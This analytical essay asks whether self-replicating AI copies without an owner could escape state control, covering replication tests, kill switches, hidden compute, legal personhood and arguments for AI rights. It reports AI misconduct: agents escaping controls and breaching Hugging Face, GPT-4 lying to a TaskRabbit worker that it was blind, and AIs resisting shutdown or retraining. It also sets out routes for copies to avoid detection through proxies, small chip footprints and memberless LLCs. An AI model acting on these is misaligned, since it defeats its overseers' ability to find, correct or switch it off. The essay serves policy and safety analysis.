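
AI systems could end up running without an owner through a routine mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which an organisation deploys agents for a task, and some of them copy themselves and obtain their own compute. The organisation believes it has shut them all down, but the copies keep running, and nobody has the authority to stop them on every system they have reached.

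### What tests have found

The most systematic evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The institute gave models 11 tasks, each a simplified version of one part of the process, such as obtaining compute. The best model's success rate was below 5 per cent in early 2023, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

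A model with that score would complete the whole process less than 60 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would finish about 13 per cent of the time. In fact, the models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. They would also have to avoid detection throughout.

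The AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real conditions, and it found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that the results are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. If a model did succeed, the institute expects the harm to fall between that of a bad spam bot and that of costly cyberattacks, and warns that the harm may be hard to undo.

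Those results are more than a year old. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in 2026 tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, copies crossed borders as easily as they moved within a region. But the researchers call their estimate of how far copies could spread an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved in the tests, thinks defenders would almost certainly notice models this large as they spread (quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

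Developers' agents have also reached outside systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches by its models that month. These agents had owners who could stop them, so the incidents don't show that agents could keep running without their developer's servers. But owners can be slow to notice a breach. OpenAI says it identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended.

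### What copies could do without

A multinational that leaves a country has to move its engineers and their families or train new engineers. Copies of an AI system have no families or offices to move. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Unlike Telegram and Binance, an unowned system would also have no managers for a state to threaten with arrest. The Pirate Bay survived the jailing of its founders but still needed people to run it, which an unowned system would not.

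States would also lose deterrence. When the United States fines one cryptocurrency exchange, others have a reason to check their customers more carefully. If *The AI Risk Spectrum* is right about selection, shutting down the copies that are easiest to find would leave copies that are harder to find on average. This would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't make the remaining copies more likely to follow the law.

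Customers would be a weaker tie too, at least for a small population of AI systems. Apple could not easily replace its customers in China, but a few thousand copies of an AI system would need only enough income to pay for their chips, and they could look for it in any country. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI system that can acquire cryptocurrency can acquire almost any other resource, because so many people accept it as payment.

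But honest work might not pay well. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so unowned copies would compete with cloud companies that sell the same model's work legally. Competition pushes the price of that work towards the cost of the compute, which leaves little money for expansion. Copies that stole their resources would avoid this problem, but their victims would have a reason to look for them.

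The system would also have no home state to defend it. Canada gave up its digital services tax because the United States took the technology companies' side. A state that switched off unowned copies in its own territory would not need to fear retaliation unless another government had found a use for them.

### What they could not do without

A firm whose factory closes for a month still has its savings, its brand and most of its workers, but a copy of an AI system stops as soon as its chip loses power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore bases its plan for containing a runaway system on the infrastructure the system needs.

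However, stopping a copy does not destroy it. The weights can sit on a disk that uses no power, and anyone with a suitable computer can restart them unchanged. The containment plan allows for this and is meant only to keep the system from operating freely. A state would have to keep denying the system chips for as long as a copy might exist.

It would also have to know which chips to switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an off switch works well for a model on known infrastructure, but would probably work less well once the activity involves several organisations or supports essential services. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building systems to detect suspicious agents and cut off their resources, because powerful AI runs on many computers and can't be shut down from a single point.

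A government that couldn't find the copies could try to switch off everything. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that considered shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. He doubts even this would be enough, since some data centres are shielded. It would also do enormous damage to the country that tried it. Russia gave up on blocking Telegram after the attempt disrupted shops and banks, which was a tiny fraction of that damage.

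A week of uncertainty about who was responsible would matter even more between states. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised a US president on a global cyberattack. In all four runs, the government struggled at first to attribute the attack, and participants learned about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Until then, they could not rule out a foreign government. Few states would cut power to their own data centres at a rival's request while the rival might be blaming them for the attack.

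A system would be tied to chips much more strongly if it tried to build its own successor. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A scattered population of systems would therefore fall behind unless developers kept publishing new weights. But he also cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today could be matched in four years with about 120.

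### How many copies could run unnoticed?

In this calculation, a copy is one stream of work, like one employee. Many copies can share a single set of weights in a computer's memory, so the result depends heavily on the number of copies per chip.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, has published speeds and costs for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each chip can run about 5 copies of the model at 141 tokens a second per copy, or about 140 copies at 64 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of a word, so even the slower copies write nearly 50 words a second.

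The firm's figures imply a cost of about USD 1.90 per chip per hour. A rack draws roughly 120 kW, so with cooling each chip needs about 2 kW. The first row of the table assumes one copy per chip, and the other rows use the measured speeds.

| Copies per chip | Power for 10,000 copies | Yearly cost of 10,000 copies | Power for 1 million copies | Yearly cost of 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
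| 1 | 20 MW | USD 166 million | 2,000 MW | USD 16.6 billion |
| 5 | 4 MW | USD 33 million | 400 MW | USD 3.3 billion |
| 15 | 1.3 MW | USD 11 million | 133 MW | USD 1.1 billion |
| 140 | 0.14 MW | USD 1.2 million | 14 MW | USD 0.12 billion |

The last row is probably too favourable. In the tests, each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. If the published speeds count both, the number of copies per chip is a ninth as large, or about 0.6 to 16. An agent that works on a task for days must also keep far more text in memory than these requests contain, which leaves less room for other copies.

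Sharing also works best on large, closely connected groups of chips. A GB200 has less than 0.2 terabytes of memory, so even a single copy of a model with one terabyte of weights needs at least six. A population scattered over small groups of older chips would be harder to find, but far fewer copies could run for the same money.

Ten thousand copies might still run without any government noticing. In the most favourable case they would need one rack, which a cloud company could rent out as an ordinary order. If each copy needed its own chip, they would spend USD 166 million a year, and the cloud company would want to know who was paying.

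The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies suggests how small a group of chips officials are prepared to track. Its threshold is equal to roughly 300 GB200s, which could run between 300 and 42,000 copies of an AI system. A government could use a similar threshold for customers that nobody can identify.

A million copies would be much harder to hide. At one copy per chip, they would need nearly twice as much power as the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, and running them would cost more than three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. At five per chip, they would need half as much power as San Diego. They would fit in a small data centre only in the most favourable case, and would still need about 7,000 of the newest chips, a fifth of the number that the Emirati company G42 needed American permission to buy.

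Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6. The range is wide because long requests take much more computing than short ones. A million copies producing 64 tokens a second each would have used between 0.3 and 13 per cent of that capacity, and ten thousand would have used at most 0.13 per cent.

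The supply of chips is growing three- to fourfold a year, so a fixed number of unowned AI copies would take up a smaller share of it each year. But demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the copies would have to outbid paying customers for the same chips.

A million copies would not stand out among the world's AI systems by number alone. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough hardware for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. The leading developers also could not find a rogue population just by checking their own computers, because they probably don't use most AI compute (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

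Thousands of copies could therefore run without a government noticing, though the company renting out the chips might notice. Whether hundreds of thousands could do the same depends on how many copies each chip can run, but in most of these cases a government would have to consent or be very careless.

### Could copies run without data centres?

Small models might not need data centres. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that such models could be months away from copying themselves across ordinary household devices connected to the internet. The power would come from many homes in many countries, so no single state would host the system and there would be no central place to switch it off.

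In Anthropic's tests, models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence reliably (Otago Daily Times, *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*). Stronger models completed it, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). Anthropic thinks small models could become able to self-replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but it expects self-replicating systems to spread slowly.

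Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is. Anthropic does sell AI systems, and a rate of improvement is weak evidence about a particular month. But the warning shows a gap in the scale calculation, which assumes a large model. Small models can do less, so, at least for now, the populations that states would find hardest to switch off would also be the least capable.

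### Would one willing state be enough?

One small state's licence was enough for Binance, but a large population of AI systems would need much more from its host. Tax havens have mostly hosted companies that exist only on paper, which need a registry and some lawyers. Bermuda's electricity system has a peak load of around 100 MW, and a million copies of an AI system, running five per chip, would need about four times that.

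Ireland could provide the power, since its data centres already used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2024. But it is bound by EU law and could lose the American firms based there, so it would probably not defy both the EU and the United States.

The host would also need chips. The United States can stop new ones from reaching most countries, and existing ones wear out. Barnett points out that a state could stockpile chips before a ban took effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He thinks other states could deal with a few holdouts through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, unless the holdouts had a lot of untracked hardware.

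The most capable host would therefore be a large state that already had the chips and could withstand the pressure. China, with about a tenth of the world's AI compute, has far more than any population in the table would need. But it would have little reason to shelter a system that it couldn't control and that might attack Chinese networks too. A government might still shelter one by accident, by refusing to let a rival inspect its data centres. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but he doubts that today's leaders would agree to similar inspections for AI.

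A country willing to host the copies would have a great deal of power over them. Suppose the copies there earn USD 100 million a year after paying for chips and electricity, and could earn 30 million on the chips available to them elsewhere. The host could charge them up to 70 million more before they did better by leaving. Sending the files abroad costs almost nothing, so the copies' bargaining power would depend entirely on what they could earn on chips elsewhere. If no other chips were available, the host could take the whole 100 million.

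A state could also demand obedience instead of money. If it decided what the AI copies worked on and switched off those that refused, it would in practice be their owner, and other governments would know to threaten it.

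## Does lacking legal standing loosen or tighten the ties?

Lacking legal standing loosens an AI system's ties because the system has no legal rights to lose by disobeying a state, but it also tightens them because the state can take whatever the system uses without having to prove anything against it. Companies have legal standing, which means they can own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name. No major legal system gives this standing to AI systems.

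Current law treats an AI system as a tool or as someone's property. If a shop's ordering software buys 1,000 pairs of laces, the contract binds the shop, and the shop can delete the software at any time. If nobody owns an AI system, its contracts probably bind nobody, and nobody has the right to object if someone deletes it.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal standing for AI systems in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, along with plants, animals, bodies of water and the weather. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights of companies as well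 as people, so Utah can't give an AI system even the limited standing of a company.

Other states may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and Tennessee's legislature sent one to the governor in April (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*). In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed another, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

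Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their software, for example when a self-driving car crashes (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). A ban on AI personhood makes sense for systems with owners, because a company could otherwise give its riskiest work to an AI "person" with no money to pay damages. But if a system has no owner, there is no company to hold responsible, even with the ban.

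The Regulatory Review calls these laws premature because research on AI cognition is still producing results. That objection applies more to declaring that AI can't be conscious than to denying it standing, because companies can sue without being conscious. Lawmakers could settle standing either way without waiting for the research.

### Why a system without rights has less to lose

Suppose the shoe company could gain 10 by breaking a safety rule, with a 50 per cent chance of a fine of 40. The expected fine is 20, so the company obeys.

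Suppose an unowned AI system holds 40 in cryptocurrency. No court can fine it, but officials can seize the money if they find it. If they would do so whether or not the system had broken a rule, the threat of seizure gives it no reason to obey, unless breaking the rule makes discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the expected loss would increase by 8, which is less than the gain of 10 from breaking the rule.

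*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) likewise argues that further penalties do almost nothing to deter AI systems that expect people to switch them off, because those systems already expect the worst.

An ordinary company also obeys the law to keep its licences, investors and access to courts. An unowned AI system has none of these, so a state has fewer ways to punish it for a small offence without destroying it.

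### Why the same system is easier to rob

A company can make a government justify its actions in court. Anthropic won most of its California case partly because the Defense Department had given it no chance to respond before punishing it. An unowned AI system couldn't have brought the case.

An AI system can hold cryptocurrency in practice, because whoever knows the secret key can spend it. The system would be just as exposed to thieves as a company is, but it couldn't ask a court to help recover stolen coins. When thieves took cryptocurrency from Binance, the company got a court in Abu Dhabi to freeze the assets.

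No court would enforce an AI system's bargains either. If a cloud provider took a year's rent from a company and cut off its chips after a month, the company could sue for the other eleven months. An AI system couldn't sue, so it would have to pay in small instalments, probably at a higher price. A program that holds the payment until delivery can handle the exchange of one digital asset for another, but it can't verify that somebody has repaired a server.

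### Acting through people and companies

An AI system can get around some of these problems by using a proxy, a person or company that can sign a lease, open a bank account and go to court on its behalf. But the proxy has a home, a passport and assets, so a state can threaten the proxy even if it can't threaten the system.

A proxy can also cheat. Suppose one holds 100 for the system and earns a fee of 5 a month. If the proxy expects the job to last less than 20 months, keeping the 100 pays better than collecting the fees, and the system can't sue. The system could leave less money with each proxy, but it would then need more proxies, and the police would have more people to find.

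Some proxies might not know they are working for an AI system. Salib and Goldstein recall a safety test in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. When the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind. Governments can't deter people who don't realise they are helping an AI system, though they can make banks and cloud companies check who their customers are.

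### Can a state sanction code that nobody owns?

Courts have already dealt with software whose makers had given up control of it. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it. The Treasury was worried about some of its users, including North Korea. The service included smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly). The developers had made some of these programs impossible to change or remove.

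Six users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, but a district court sided with the Treasury. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court treated Tornado Cash as an entity and found that its DAO had an interest in the programs because they brought in revenue. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members usually govern a project by voting with digital tokens.

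On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed this decision. The sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court held that the unchangeable programs were not property. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that nobody can own the programs or stop others from using them. The court also rejected the argument that the programs were contracts or services, according to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024).

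The ruling shows that a law written for things with owners may not apply to something without one. But the judges were interpreting a single statute, and they noted that Congress could update it. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* adds that the Justice Department could still prosecute the people involved. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

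An AI system would also find it hard to use this ruling. Its weights are stored on particular computers, and whoever owns those computers can delete the weights or stop others from using them. Even if a court decided that nobody owned the weights, it could still let the state seize the computers.

### Ooki DAO

In the Ooki DAO case, a court found that a group of people was behind the software. Two founders had run a cryptocurrency trading platform through a company until 2021, when they handed control to a DAO. One of them told users that if regulators asked the founders to comply, they could do nothing because they had given everything to the community.

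The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO in California in 2022 for offering illegal trading. The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this and held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a legal category for groups that act together without forming a company. He also ordered the regulator to serve the founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay USD 643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

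The judge could treat the DAO as an association because people held tokens and voted. An AI system that nobody directs has no such members. If it paid people to vote, sign leases or hold accounts, a court might treat them as an association without limited liability. But the Ooki judgment is a weak precedent, since the DAO never argued its side.

### Can software already run a company?

An AI system might get most of the benefits of legal standing without any change in the law. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC) to do this (*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*). An LLC is an American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves.

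*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) argues that software could make contracts, own property, sue and be sued through a limited liability company (LLC). A person forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides. The person then transfers money or equipment to the company and resigns as its only member. If the company survives with no members, the program controls a legal person. The program doesn't need to be intelligent, and could be as simple as the software that runs a vending machine.

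The last step is the weak point, because a model law that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. LoPucki wrote in April 2018 that legal scholars agreed anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. But the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued later that year, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, that LLC laws do not offer AI systems this route to personhood.

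Bayern responded to such doubts in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). He rejects the idea that courts would block these companies because they are unfamiliar, because judges fear a robot takeover or because law exists to protect people. He may be right about the wording of the statutes, but he is predicting how judges would rule, and no court seems to have ruled on a company built this way.

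Utah's ban might not stop such a company, because it bars the state from recognising AI as a person, and the state would be recognising the LLC.

LoPucki thinks states would struggle to stop these companies even if they wanted to. Because registration brings in fees, one state may accept a company that others refuse. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register. In March 2025 the US Treasury made control harder to trace by exempting domestic companies from a rule that would have required most small ones to report who controls them. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern similarly argues that the number of jurisdictions makes such companies very hard to prevent.

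American banks normally have to ask even a registered company to name a person who controls it when it opens an account. A company with no members could find somebody to pose as that person, but it would then depend on a proxy again.

Owning property through a company would also give the AI system something to lose. If the LLC owned valuable chips, a state could fine it like any other company, and the LLC could contest the fine in court. If the LLC owned nothing, the system could abandon it and register another for a few hundred dollars. Legal standing therefore ties a system to a state only if the system keeps valuable property in the company, and that property also makes the system easier to find.

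### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want governments to give AI systems legal standing. They argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AI systems are conscious.

They consider systems about as capable as people, whose goals conflict with people's. The owner of such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and a system that foresaw this would have reason to resist. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disable the other.

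| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

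A right not to be deleted may not solve the problem. Suppose people still make AIs work for them but have to treat them better, so that obedient AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. People might also take the right away later, because honoring it means giving something up.

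A contract not to attack would fail too, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from each trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

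They leave out discounting, which counts later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the discount is large, no number of trades is enough. If the value of a trade falls by a share d each round, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. This allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year with daily trades, but only about 0.7 per cent with monthly trades. A risk that the government will repeal the rights has the same effect as a discount.

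Trade doesn't guarantee peace even without discounting, because AIs that expect humans to attack do better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think granting rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This makes the mechanism plausible, but Hindu and Muslim traders could not copy themselves or do all of each other's work.

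### Would rights make AI systems too powerful?

The strongest reason to refuse these rights is that AI systems could use them to accumulate money, chips and influence until they no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously, but reply that power alone doesn't make an attack worthwhile, because war destroys resources and ends trade.

In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. This remains true as AIs get stronger, but the terms get worse for people. If AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent from war and would want at least that much to keep the peace. People could then get at most 28 per cent.

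Trade also has to remain worthwhile for AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better at every job might hire people if it had more valuable uses for its chips. This argument works if the AI is short of chips, because people don't need them to live. But people do need energy, so if the AI is short of that, the argument fails and the AI has reason to take the energy for itself. Data centre builders already wait years for electricity in some places, so an energy shortage is at least plausible.

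Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Courts could stop recognising an AI's property and contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. These limits would be hard to enforce against copies that a government couldn't find.

They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights, and note that foreign companies often have secure property rights without a vote. Such companies can still influence politics, as Canada's repeal of its digital services tax suggests, and an AI system with enough money could hire lobbyists.

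*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much stronger rights for AI systems, including an inalienable right to own their weights and the compute they need to exist. States would then lose their strongest hold over an unowned system, the power to cut off its chips. The paper argues that an AI would still have rational reasons to keep its side of the bargain, but if this is wrong, states would already have given up their lawful means of switching the system off.

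*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and the balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with safety. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without harming it permanently. A state could therefore grant AI systems rights and still suspend one while a court heard the case, much as courts freeze a company's bank account before a trial.
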